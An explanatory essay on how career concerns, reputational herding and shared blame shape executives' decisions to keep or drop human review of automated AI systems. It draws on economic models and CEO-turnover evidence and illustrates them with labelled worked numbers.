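# Career Concerns, Herding and Shared Blame in Corporate Decisions to Automate

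## The claim, its rival and the terms both need

Career concerns are the ways people's decisions change because they want employers to think well of their ability. Economists have modelled them since the early 1980s, mostly to explain how hard managers work and which investments they choose. The same reasoning applies to the newer decision of whether to keep people checking what an automated system does. Some argue that managers drop these checks because their peers do, and because employers forgive a failure that many firms share. Others argue that managers who fear for their careers are too cautious, and keep the checks long after they stop being worth the cost.

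Suppose an executive is in charge of an AI system that pays refunds, grants loans or writes code, and a team of employees checks its output before anything takes effect. The team is slow and expensive, and on most days it finds nothing important. Removing it would save the firm money every month but, on rare occasions, let a serious error through. Some errors would only be embarrassing, as when Air Canada's chatbot, according to Fortune, told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, but others could bankrupt a lender.

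Many firms already face this choice in software development. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45 per cent of respondents, and 47 per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the agents themselves wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and the 47 per cent may well include respondents whose firms also have a person review the code.

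For the executive's career, much depends on what other firms have done. If the claim about shared failure is right, the four outcomes look like this:

| | Peers have removed review | Peers have kept review |
|---|---|---|
| Executive removes review | In quiet years costs match the peers' and nobody notices. After a severe failure the executive can answer that the whole industry worked this way. | In quiet years costs are below the peers' and the executive gets the credit. After a severe failure the executive is the one who dropped a check that everybody else kept. |
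| Executive keeps review | In quiet years costs are above the peers' and the board may suspect timidity. If a peer suffers a severe failure, the executive looks prudent. | In quiet years nothing sets the executive apart. If an error slips past the reviewers, the executive followed normal procedure. |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing review adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe failure, and that the savings are worth 1 unit a year to the executive's career. A failure sets that career back 100 units if only this executive has removed review, but 30 if peers have too. Removing review alone therefore brings a gain of 1 unit a year and an expected loss of 2, so the executive keeps it. Once peers have removed review, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and the executive removes it too, although the system makes the same errors as before.

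More generally, write $q$ for the added chance of failure, $G$ for the career gain from the savings, and $L$ for the career loss from a failure. Forgiveness for shared failure changes the decision only when

$$q\,L_{\text{shared}} < G < q\,L_{\text{alone}}.$$

If boards punish both kinds of failure alike, no value of $G$ satisfies this, and the peers' example offers no protection.

### Four premises, and a rival that accepts one of them

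The claim is a chain, and each link can break separately:

1. Managers care what the job market thinks of their ability.
2. Boards and future employers judge managers against their peers.
3. They penalise a manager less for a failure that the peers share.
4. Managers therefore copy peers who remove oversight, even when their own information tells them not to.

Economists call the behaviour in the last step reputational herding, which means copying others against one's own information because copying protects one's reputation. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built the best-known model of it in 1990. The same step can also discourage automation. Where every peer still employs reviewers, the first three premises give an executive a reason to keep them. The premises can explain why firms end up alike, but not why the first firm automated, because its executive had no automating peers to copy.

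People who hold the rival view agree that managers fear for their careers, but conclude that this fear makes them keep human review. The savings from dropping review come in small amounts that few people notice, whereas a severe failure has a date, victims and a memo that somebody signed. So the executive keeps the reviewers even when they cost more than the errors they prevent. This is a defensive decision, in which someone chooses an option they think is worse for the organisation because it is easier to justify if things go wrong. On this view, an executive who removes the human is hardly safer when other firms have done the same, because $L_{\text{shared}}$ is nearly as large as $L_{\text{alone}}$, and both $qL_{\text{shared}}$ and $qL_{\text{alone}}$ exceed $G$.

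The disagreement is therefore largely about how large the effects are, and the answer may differ from one setting to another. A software team that can undo a bad change within minutes risks much less than a bank that has already lent the money.

### Career concerns and comparison with peers

The standard account of career concerns comes from the economist Bengt Holmstrom, who wrote it in 1982 and published it much later. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, set out to test a suggestion by Eugene Fama that managers' care for their reputations would make them work properly without any performance pay. In the model nobody knows the manager's talent $\eta$ for certain, the manager included. Output in each period is

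$$y_t = \eta + a_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $a_t$ is effort, which only the manager sees, and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. Employers compete for managers, so they pay a wage equal to the output they expect. After each period they subtract the effort they assumed, which leaves $z_t = \eta + \varepsilon_t$, and they revise their estimate of talent from $m_t$ to

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{h_t m_t + h_\varepsilon z_t}{h_t + h_\varepsilon}.$$

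$h_t$ measures how sure employers already were of the manager's talent, and $h_\varepsilon$ measures how reliable a single result is. A bad result therefore does the most damage when employers know little about the manager, and the least when results depend mostly on luck. Contracts don't tie pay to performance, but today's result affects every later wage. The manager works hard, but employers expect this and so aren't misled about the manager's talent. Slacking would make the manager look untalented. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some mathematical errors without qualitatively changing the results.

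Fama was right only under narrow conditions. People early in their careers may work too hard and older people too little, according to the account of Holmstrom's Nobel-winning work in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016).

Holmstrom treats investments as tests of talent, and this part of his argument matters most for automation. Suppose employers think a manager is 50 per cent likely to be talented, and the manager can choose between two projects that each succeed 70 per cent of the time overall. In the revealing project, a talented manager succeeds 90 per cent of the time and an untalented one 50 per cent; in the murky project, the figures are 75 and 65 per cent. By Bayes' rule, failure cuts the estimated chance of talent to about 17 per cent in the revealing project, but only to about 42 per cent in the murky one. If the payoffs are equal, the firm has no reason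 to prefer either project, but a manager who dislikes risk prefers the murky one. In Holmstrom's words, such a manager favours investments that leave him "protected by exogenous reasons for investment failure".

The claim builds on this idea, because when a whole industry fails, the cause looks exogenous. The rival claim can start from the same model. An investment that tests a manager's talent does not change the manager's expected reputation but adds risk, so a risk-averse manager would rather propose no investment. Holmstrom remarked that firms complain more often about managers being too timid than too bold.

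Relative performance evaluation means judging a manager against peers to discount shocks common to the industry. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, essentially all of which do well when oil prices rise, whoever runs them. An employer who looks only at one company's results will pay its chief executive for luck. Comparison with peers removes the shared part of that luck. For the executive who dropped review, this excuses a failure that everyone suffered, but it makes a lone failure more damaging because the employer can rule out an industry-wide shock as the cause.

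Researchers disagree about whether boards judge this way. Gibbons and Murphy found strong evidence that they do in pay and retention decisions in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (1990), but Jenter and Kanaan showed in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015) that boards dismiss more chief executives after the whole industry has done badly. The third premise needs separate evidence.

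### Failing conventionally

The idea predates the models. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes described a long-term investor who ignores the crowd when a committee, board or bank manages the funds. Most people consider such an investor rash. Success only confirms their opinion, and failure brings little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This goes further than the third premise, since even success does not help the unconventional investor's reputation.

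Five years earlier, Keynes's *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931) had described how banks lent against assets with a safety margin. Bankers conventionally considered 20 to 30 per cent adequate for marketable assets, but share prices in most countries fell by 40 to 50 per cent on average, which wiped out the margins at many banks at once. Keynes wrote that a "sound" banker is one who fails "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him.

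The investor who fails conventionally can point to common practice as an excuse, meaning that many firms run a process the same way, whether or not they fail together. The banker can also point to common failure, meaning that many firms suffer the same failure at about the same time.

Suppose ten lenders all stop having people check loans, and in the third year one lender's system approves thousands of bad loans. Its executive can say that everybody worked this way. But a board that compares the ten firms sees nine that did the same without harm, and may well conclude that this executive ran the system badly. Now suppose all ten bought the same model from one supplier and a flaw hits them in the same week. The executive's results are then no worse than anyone else's. An executive can thus cite common practice to defend the decision to automate, and common failure to defend the result. Rare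 failures tend to hit one firm at a time unless the firms share a cause, such as a supplier, so an executive who joins the herd can rely on the first defence much more than the second.

The business version is the saying "No one ever got fired for buying IBM." Nobody seems to know who coined it. The earliest printed use in *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold*, an online collection of quotations, is from the trade magazine *Mini-Micro Systems* in 1978, where the writer already called it conventional wisdom. A Dallas newspaper described it in 1985 as a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s, but the collection has no example from that decade. According to The Jakarta Post's *Nobody ever got fired for buying from IBM* (2017), computer salespeople often used the line in the 1970s and 1980s. A sales slogan is poor evidence about who lost their job, and it is also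 ambiguous advice for the executive, because the safe choice might be the market leader's AI system or another year of human reviewers.

### Four reasons to copy a rival

A manager who drops review after a competitor does may have reasons unrelated to reputation. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, sort the rational motives for herding into reputation, learning, and payoffs that rise as more people do the same thing. For automation, it helps to divide these payoffs further into those that come from customers and those that come from technology.

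The motive in the claim is reputation. A manager has this motive because somebody else evaluates them, so an owner who answers to no one would not have it.

Learning from others would also influence that owner. Informational herding is copying others because their choices reveal what they know, and *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) illustrates how far it can go. In a version of its example applied to review, managers at several firms decide in turn whether to drop it. Before any evidence comes in, dropping it is as likely to be right as wrong. Each manager then runs a private pilot study that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The first manager follows the pilot. The second manager also follows their own pilot if it agrees with the first manager's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is evenly balanced.

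If the first two managers both drop review, the third should drop it too, whatever the third pilot showed. An unfavourable third pilot cancels the first manager's favourable one, but the second manager's choice still raises the chance that dropping review is right to about 57 per cent. Every later manager is in the same position, so no further pilot affects the decision. With weaker pilots, right 55 per cent of the time, Bikhchandani and Sharma put the chance that the herd settles on the wrong choice at 43.4 per cent. A manager who trusted the pilot alone would be wrong 45 per cent of the time, so herding reduces the chance of error by only 1.6 percentage points.

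Fear of losing customers can lead a firm to automate even when its managers are well informed and none of them is worried about their career. A rival without reviewers may pay refunds in seconds or lend more cheaply, and customers may leave for it. Economists use the term strategic complementarity when one firm's action makes the same action more attractive to others. A rival's automation doesn't necessarily have this effect, because a firm that has already lost customers has fewer decisions left to automate and so would save less on reviewers' wages.

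Firms also see real gains from using the same technology as everyone else. As more firms automate a process, trained staff and compatible tools may become easier to find, making automation more valuable to each firm.

Firms can also act alike without copying each other. If a new model becomes accurate enough to check loans, ten lenders may drop their reviewers in the same quarter because all ten read the same test results. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and warn that it may be impossible in practice to distinguish from deliberate imitation. The reason firms act alike matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. Publishing reliable error rates could quickly change the decisions of managers who were learning from one another, but managers who were protecting their reputations might read the same figures and keep to their original choice.

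### Degrees of human oversight

"Removing review" can mean several things. Human oversight, as used here, requires a person with the authority, time and information to stop or correct an automated decision. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, so a clerk must agree to each refund before it is paid. In a looser one, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, perhaps by sampling refunds and halting payments when something looks wrong. With no human role, the system pays refunds and the firm learns of mistakes from its customers or accountants.

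One firm can use more than one of these at once. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with two colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a process in which an automated classifier rates the risk of each code change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After release, the author and the engineer on call watch for problems, even with changes that nobody had to approve, and can switch a feature off or reverse the change. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without more reversals or incidents. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40 per cent.

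An executive who moves from approval to this kind of monitoring removes much less oversight than one who leaves the system alone, though a competitor might describe both as having "dropped human review". It is just as easy to mistake formal approval for oversight. A firm can require a person to approve every change and still have little oversight if that person lacks the time or understanding to refuse. In the survey that Kerner reported, only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

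## How concern for reputation leads managers to copy one another

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market can rationally herd, although society loses by it. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. To apply the model to oversight, we can treat the investment as removing human review from an automated process. The leader is the manager who decides first, and the follower is the manager at another firm who decides next.

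### The leader, the follower and their employers

The model runs as follows:

1. Each manager is either able or less able. Nobody knows which, including the manager.
2. Each manager privately receives some evidence, such as the result of a pilot study, on whether dropping review is safe. An able manager's evidence is informative, and a less able manager's is noise.
3. The leader drops review or keeps it.
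4. The follower sees the leader's choice, but not the leader's pilot, and then chooses too.
5. Everybody learns whether dropping review was safe. Employers compare this with the two choices and revise their opinion of each manager.

Scharfstein and Stein assume that managers care only about how able others think they are, and that able managers tend to receive the same evidence. As Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, able managers observe "a piece of the same truth", while less able managers observe unrelated noise. Able managers therefore also tend to be wrong together when the evidence misleads them. As a result, agreeing with another manager is a sign of ability, even when both turn out to be wrong.

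Employers revise their opinion by Bayes' rule. Write $\theta$ for the share of managers who are able and $E$ for everything employers have seen, meaning both choices and the result. The chance that a manager is able becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta\,\Pr(E\mid \text{able})}{\theta\,\Pr(E\mid \text{able}) + (1-\theta)\,\Pr(E\mid \text{less able})}.$$

Suppose half of managers are able. An able manager's pilot is right 90 per cent of the time, a less able manager's is right half the time, and two able managers always get the same result. Before the pilots, dropping review is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Suppose also that employers believe each manager acts on the result of their own pilot.

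Take a follower who was wrong when the leader was right. If the follower is able, the leader can't be, because two able managers would have agreed. The chance of seeing this is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. If the follower is less able, the chance is 0.35, because leaders are right 70 per cent of the time on average and the follower's pilot is a coin toss. Half of managers are able, so the follower's chance of being able is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.35), or about 0.07. The other cases work the same way:

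| What employers see | Follower's chance of being able, if able managers get the same evidence | The same, if all evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| The follower alone was right | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Both were wrong | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The follower alone was wrong | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If the leader has dropped review and the follower's pilot indicates that this is unsafe, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the follower thinks each outcome equally likely. Copying the leader will bring a reputation of 0.66 or 0.33, an average of about 0.50. Keeping the reviewers will bring 0.60 or 0.07, an average of 0.33, so the follower copies the leader. Employers can do this calculation too, so they can't go on believing that the follower acts on the pilot, and honest behaviour breaks down. By the same arithmetic, a follower with a favourable pilot keeps the reviewers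 if the leader kept them.

If the managers' evidence is independent, copying and dissent both yield about 0.40, so the follower has no reason to copy. This is why Scharfstein and Stein hold that herding occurs only if able managers make some of the same mistakes.

Once employers expect copying, they learn nothing about the follower from the follower's choice, so their opinion of the follower stays at 0.50 whether or not the system fails. The leader acted on a pilot, and employers judge the leader on that alone, at 0.64 after a success and 0.17 after a failure. If both firms drop review and both suffer a severe failure, the leader therefore bears all the blame and the follower bears none. Economists call this effect "sharing the blame", but the 0.33 for a shared failure explains only why the follower is tempted to copy. An executive is protected from blame only if someone else has gone first.

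The managers in the model have no stake in profits, so their choices serve only to influence what employers think of them. Moreno de Barreda points out that the follower could just as well always do the opposite of the leader, as long as everyone expected it. A real executive also has a budget to meet, and the savings would give them a reason to drop review whatever the leader did.

Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, find in this model Keynes's remark that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. The remark doesn't hold with the numbers above, because a follower who is right alone ends at 0.60 and one who fails along with the leader ends at 0.33. If able managers are right only 60 per cent of the time, however, two able managers are often wrong together, so a shared failure leaves the follower at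 0.57, while being right alone leaves the follower at 0.40. The order switches when able managers are right 75 per cent of the time, and Keynes's remark applies below that level, where even good judges often go wrong. This could well include forecasts of how often a new AI system will fail badly, because nobody has much experience to judge from.

### Whether able managers have to make the same mistakes

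Ten years later, in an *American Economic Review* comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) argued that managers will herd even if their evidence is independent. They said Scharfstein and Stein had missed this because of a special assumption that a manager's own evidence, taken by itself, reveals nothing about the manager's ability. In the worked example, this assumption holds only if dropping review is initially exactly as likely to be safe as unsafe, and those even odds produce the tie at 0.40.

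Suppose instead that people initially think dropping review is 60 per cent likely to be safe, and that all evidence is independent. The leader's pilot is favourable, so the leader drops review. The follower's pilot is unfavourable, which cancels out the leader's and returns the chance that dropping review is safe to 60 per cent. The follower's expected reputation is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.17, or about 0.45, from copying the leader, and about 0.36 from keeping the reviewers. A follower who wants to look able therefore copies the leader, because that choice is more likely to prove right.

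In this version employers treat a shared failure the same as a lone one, since both leave the follower at 0.17. The leader's choice changes the follower's estimate of the danger but not the penalty for failure. Copying therefore doesn't require employers to penalise a shared failure less. That smaller penalty is the third of the four premises behind the claim about oversight, and the fourth doesn't depend on it.

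This closely resembles informational herding in its mechanics, as Ottaviani and Sørensen stress, but the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a firm gains 1 unit by dropping review if that is safe and loses 2 if it isn't. An owner who had seen the follower's evidence would expect a payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 and would keep the reviewers. The manager drops them, because employers in the model judge only whether the manager was right, not how much a mistake cost. Where failures are rare and very expensive, the choice more likely to be right can easily have the lower expected payoff.

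The same reasoning can apply to a manager with nobody to copy. In the example, the average accuracy of a pilot is 70 per cent. If people initially put the chance that dropping review is safe above that figure, even the leader ignores an unfavourable pilot. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a related result by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak, in which a firm with better information than its observers chooses the project they already favour. Perhaps the first firm to drop review conforms to investors who already believe that the technology works.

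How well this argument applies depends on which mistakes employers punish. In these models, wrongly keeping reviewers damages a manager's reputation as much as wrongly dropping them. But a board might well forgive a few million in needless wages more readily than a disaster. If so, backing the likelier outcome is no longer the safe choice for a manager's reputation.

Stein and Scharfstein (2000) answered Ottaviani and Sørensen in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a two-page reply in the same issue. Ottaviani and Sørensen accept that shared mistakes add to the tendency to herd, and they describe situations in which herding can't happen without them. One arises when firms' circumstances are so different that a leader's choice gives the follower no information. For example, a hospital's decision to drop review of its appointment system gives a bank very little information about loans. The bank's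 manager could have reason to copy the hospital's only if able managers' evidence were linked, and Ottaviani and Sørensen see no particular reason to expect such a link between unrelated decisions. Banks that buy credit models from the same supplier are much closer to the case Scharfstein and Stein had in mind.

### Managers who gain by standing apart

So far neither manager knows whether they are able. Most executives presumably have some idea, and this weakens herding. In the earlier case of even odds and shared evidence, suppose each manager also has a private hint about their own ability. The formulas in Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment imply that a follower can then safely contradict the leader once the hint puts the follower's own chance of being able above two-thirds. With independent evidence, about 60 per cent is enough. Between these two figures, herding does depend on able managers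 making the same mistakes.

When confident managers tend to dissent, some less confident managers will contradict the leader just to resemble them. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". It also wastes information, because these managers depart from a sensible choice for no good reason. An executive might drop review when peer firms all keep it, or conspicuously keep it when they drop it, with little evidence in either case.

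Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, follow one manager who invests in a project, receives new information as it goes on, and wants to appear to learn quickly. At first the manager reacts more strongly to private information than it deserves, because a fast learner would have good information early and act on it boldly. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't adjust the investment when new information arrives, because changing course would be an admission that the earlier information was poor. Prendergast and Stole derive both behaviours purely from what others learn about the manager's competence, not from the manager's attitude to risk.

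Applied to oversight, this predicts that a newly appointed executive with a mildly encouraging pilot will remove more review than the pilot justifies. If customer complaints two years later suggest that the system makes more mistakes than it did in the pilot, the same executive will be slow to bring the reviewers back. An executive who began by expanding review would be just as slow to cut it. This behavior doesn't depend on what peers do, so a firm that persists with a bad decision to automate isn't necessarily following a herd.

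In *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, the outcome also depends on what managers know about their own ability. A manager chooses between a safe project and a risky one whose success depends partly on ability. If managers know no more about their ability than employers do, choosing the safe project reveals nothing about it and so protects those who dislike risk, much as in Holmstrom's account. If managers privately know their ability, the paper shows that they always invest too much in the risky project. Confident managers have more reason to take the risk, so avoiding it begins to look like a sign of low ability. Keeping the reviewers would be the safe project here, and an executive might drop them for fear of seeming unable to run the system without help.

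*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) explains why most managers might stay with the industry standard even when an innovation is plainly better. A board can compare managers with their peers more accurately when they do what their peers do, and this accuracy helps some managers but endangers others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a board dismisses any manager whose ability it estimates at below 40. Its estimate has a standard error of 5 points if the manager follows the industry and 20 points if the manager innovates, and the innovation adds 3 points to results.

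| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal under the industry standard | Chance of dismissal under the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 84% | 54% |
| 50 | 2% | 26% |
| 80 | Almost none | 2% |

The manager at 50 stays with the industry. The manager at 35 innovates because a noisy comparison offers some hope, and the manager at 80 is safe enough to take the better project. Hirshleifer and Teoh likewise summarise Zwiebel's result as showing that middling managers herd, while the very good and the very poor deviate. Success always helps a reputation in this model, so Zwiebel's managers conform even without the unforgiving committee Keynes described. As long as most firms employ reviewers, middling managers will employ them too. If most firms stop, the accurate comparison will be among firms without reviewers, and the same caution will lead middling managers to remove theirs. The first firms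 to stop should therefore include both the best-run and the worst-run, which makes them a poor guide for everybody else.

### Evidence from analysts, bankers and the laboratory

Herding is hard to observe because, by Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition, it depends on what an investor would have done without knowing what others decided. When a firm makes a decision, there is seldom a record of what the manager would have chosen alone.

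Yan (2025) partly solved this problem in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*. In Yan's model, a high reputation makes people less likely to herd because it gives them more confidence in their own information and protects them if the result is bad. Herding is more likely when experts' information is highly correlated, which also helps to distinguish reputational herding from informational herding. Yan tested the model on stock analysts at brokerage firms, some of whom won performance awards. Winners and runners-up have similar ability, so if only the winners' behaviour changes after the award, the change in reputation is the likely cause.

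*Consequences of Winning*, Yan's earlier dissertation, reports in its abstract that analysts herded less after winning, and describes the motive for herding as a wish to avoid being "uniquely wrong". This is good evidence that standing affects copying, but weaker evidence about blame, because an award could make analysts bolder just by convincing them that they are good at the job. Yan's model includes this effect alongside the protection from penalties. Yan also notes that the prediction about reputation differs from earlier research. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, herding depends on the leader's reputation, and the follower is more likely to herd when that reputation is good because there is little to gain by contradicting someone whom employers already trust. If these patterns carry over to automation, a celebrated technology company that drops review will attract more imitators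 than an obscure one, while well-regarded executives elsewhere will be the least inclined to imitate it.

A laboratory experiment gives less support. Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, had some participants invest in turn while others acted as employers and set the investors' wages. The employers could see the investments but not the investors' ability. A sizeable share of investors followed an established trend even when no reputation was at stake, and adding concern for reputation did not seem to create substantial herding. Managers have more at stake in their careers than participants have in an experiment, so the effect could be larger in a boardroom. But the result suggests that imitation alone is not proof of career concerns.

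Evidence on executives who decide for a whole firm is scarcer. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe work by Raghuram Rajan (1994) on banks that have made bad loans. A banker who sets money aside to cover the losses admits to them, but observers blame the banker less if other banks are doing the same, because even able bankers' loans go bad in hard times. So each bank waits, and when one acts the others follow. Rajan reported that New England banks delayed and then suddenly acted together in this way in the 1990s. This is close to the idea that managers are forgiven for failures they share, though a regional slump that hit all the borrowers at once could also have made the banks act together. Rajan's bankers were also choosing when to reveal a failure that had already happened, whereas an executive who drops review risks a future one.

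### Credit for a failure that never happened

Analysts also fit the reputational model unusually well because a company eventually announces its earnings, and everybody can then check every forecast. Scharfstein and Stein similarly assume that employers learn the true state of the world whatever investments managers choose. With human review, this assumption holds only if the firm drops its reviewers, since it will then find out sooner or later whether the system makes severe errors. A firm that keeps them can't tell from a year without incident whether the system made no such errors or the reviewers caught them.

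Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, analyse a problem with the same structure. An adviser warns that a task is difficult. A worker can use a standard method, which fails exactly when the warning is correct, or an intensive one, which costs more but always succeeds. In AI oversight, the adviser could be a risk officer who warns that a system needs human reviewers. If the firm ignores the warning and the system fails, the risk officer's reputation improves. If the firm keeps the reviewers and nothing fails, no one can tell from that whether it needed them.

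In Lashkery and Lukyanov's numerical example, the adviser starts with a 31 per cent chance of being highly able. One confirmed warning raises this to 36 per cent, and one mistaken warning lowers it to 22 per cent. When workers choose the intensive method, employers learn only from an outside assessment, which produces a finding on one occasion in a hundred. After workers switch to that method, they go on trusting an adviser of low ability for 500 occasions on average. Lashkery and Lukyanov chose these numbers to prove that such an outcome can occur, not as estimates for any real firm. The example still shows why a good risk officer whose advice the firm follows gets little credit, and why a poor one who warns about everything is hard to catch.

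With this change, the leader and the follower behave differently. If the truth comes out only when somebody drops review, a leader with a favourable pilot who keeps the reviewers stays at 0.50 for certain. Dropping review brings 0.64 if the pilot is right, which happens 70 per cent of the time, and 0.17 if it is wrong, so the average is also 0.50. A leader who dislikes risk even slightly will therefore keep the reviewers.

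The follower has an even stronger reason to keep the reviewers if the leader kept them because of an unfavourable pilot. When the truth could come out, a follower who suppressed a favourable pilot to copy this leader could expect about 0.50, because both managers might be shown to have been wrong. If the truth never comes out, the follower gets 0.60, because both managers seem to have seen the same evidence. Dissent still yields 0.33. An industry can therefore keep its reviewers for a long time without discovering whether it needs them, which supports the rival view that career concerns make managers too cautious.

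When the leader has dropped review, the follower can get credit for keeping it. If the leader's system fails and the follower's firm is unharmed, employers have the comparison they lacked, and the follower who was right alone ends at 0.60 in the original example. The comparison works only if the firms are similar. A lender that kept its reviewers will get little credit when a rival's system fails if the rival used a different model or lent to riskier customers. The lender could also keep a log of the serious errors its reviewers stopped. This might persuade its own board, but other employers, who help determine what the executive is worth, may never see the log.

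Dropping review also doesn't quickly show whether a system is safe when failures are rare. Suppose a dangerous system causes a severe failure in 2 per cent of years, a safe one never does, and people initially think each is equally likely. Five clean years at one firm reduce the chance that the system is dangerous from 50 per cent to only 47. Five clean years at each of ten firms would reduce it to 27 per cent, provided their failures are independent. If all ten use one supplier's model and would fail together, their fifty clean years provide no more evidence than five, and the chance is still 47 per cent. An executive who concludes from other firms' clean records that dropping review is safe may be counting the same evidence ten times.

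The savings from dropping review appear in every budget. Even if the system is dangerous, nine in ten executives who drop review will be able to show five years of lower costs and no disaster. Malliaris and Yan (2008), in *Nickels versus Black Swans*, use fund managers' concern for reputation to explain the appeal of "nickel strategies", which usually earn a little and occasionally lose a great deal. David Hirshleifer, in a review of managers' reputational incentives, describes a "visibility bias" that encourages managers to improve short-term indicators of success. Both effects favour removing review, even when there is no peer to copy. They are strongest for executives who expect to change jobs before a failure occurs.

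If every firm has dropped human review, employers can count the failures but can't see how many of them reviewers would have stopped, or at what cost. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Cao and Hirshleifer in which everybody can observe the results of past choices, but people still settle on the worse of two projects because nobody is trying the other one. If one firm used the same supplier's system as the others but kept its reviewers, the whole industry would have a comparison, but that firm's executive would have to justify the extra wages every year until another firm's system failed.

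## Whether managers keep their jobs when the whole industry fails

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager who fails along with a peer looks more able than one who fails alone, but in Ottaviani and Sørensen's version with independent evidence, the two look equally bad. Research on who loses their job after bad results provides the best evidence on which model is closer to real life. Most of it concerns forced turnover, in which the board dismisses a chief executive or pushes them out.

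A board that fully discounted industry-wide shocks would dismiss chief executives no more often in a bad year for the industry than in a good one. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan tested this prediction in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, using 3,365 departures from 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. They classified 875 of these departures as forced and the rest as voluntary.

### Separating a firm's own losses from the industry's

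Jenter and Kanaan worked in two steps. They first estimated how a firm's shares usually move with the rest of its industry:

$$r_i = a + b\,r_{\text{industry}} + e_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the return on the firm's shares over a year. The part that the industry's return predicts is the shared component, and the remainder, $e_i$, is specific to the firm. Suppose $b$ is 0.9 and $a$ is zero. If a firm's shares fall by 30 per cent in a year when its industry falls by 20 per cent, the shared component accounts for 18 percentage points of the fall and the firm-specific component for the other 12.

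In the second step they estimated how each component changes the rate at which boards dismiss chief executives:

$$h = h_0 \exp\left(-\beta_{\text{own}}\,e_i - \beta_{\text{shared}}\,b\,r_{\text{industry}}\right).$$

$\beta_{\text{shared}}$ is zero if boards discount the industry's results completely, and equals $\beta_{\text{own}}$ if they don't discount them at all. The estimates fell in between. In one version from the *Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2014), $\beta_{\text{own}}$ is 2.53 and $\beta_{\text{shared}}$ is 1.57. At those values, a 20-point loss specific to the firm raises the rate of dismissal by about 66 per cent, and a 20-point loss that comes from the industry raises it by about 37 per cent. In other versions in the appendix, which measure the industry differently or let $b$ vary between firms, $\beta_{\text{shared}}$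 ranges from about half to four-fifths of $\beta_{\text{own}}$.

The study's best-known result is that the probability of forced turnover doubles when industry performance falls from the 90th to the 10th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that boards excuse managers for industry-wide losses. But a shared loss still threatens a manager's job less than an equal loss at that manager's firm alone, so following the herd offers some protection.

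Whether this protection changes an executive's decision depends on the savings at stake. In the made-up example of an executive deciding whether to remove human review, the executive followed peers because the penalty was 100 units for failing alone but only 30 for failing alongside them. If the penalties were instead in the ratio of 66 to 37, the penalty for a shared failure would be about 56 units. With the same added risk of 2 percentage points a year, the expected penalty would be 1.1 units, more than the saving of 1, and the executive would keep the reviewers whatever peers did. Peers' choices would change the decision only if the saving were between 1.1 and 2 units, rather than between 0.6 and 2. The 66-to-37 ratio comes from ordinary falls in share prices, and boards may treat a scandal quite differently.

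Shared blame also seems to protect some executives much better than others. Jenter and Kanaan found that industry performance has a large effect on whether chief executives who are doing worse than their peers are forced out, and only a small effect for those who are doing better. In their appendix, 389 underperformers were forced out when industry returns were below the median, against 270 when they were above it. For outperformers the numbers were 71 and 61. An executive who joins the herd can't know in advance which group they will be in. If ten lenders have the same flaw in the same week, some will have lent more than others or noticed later, so their boards can still rank them.

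When Jenter and Kanaan measured performance by changes in operating profit relative to assets, they no longer found even a partial discount for industry-wide performance. Their estimates ranged from 4.3 to 5.5 for the component of performance shared with the industry, against about 4.6 for the firm's own. These estimates are much less precise than those for share prices, so they don't prove that boards ignore the industry when they read the accounts, but they give executives little reason to expect leniency when the whole industry does badly.

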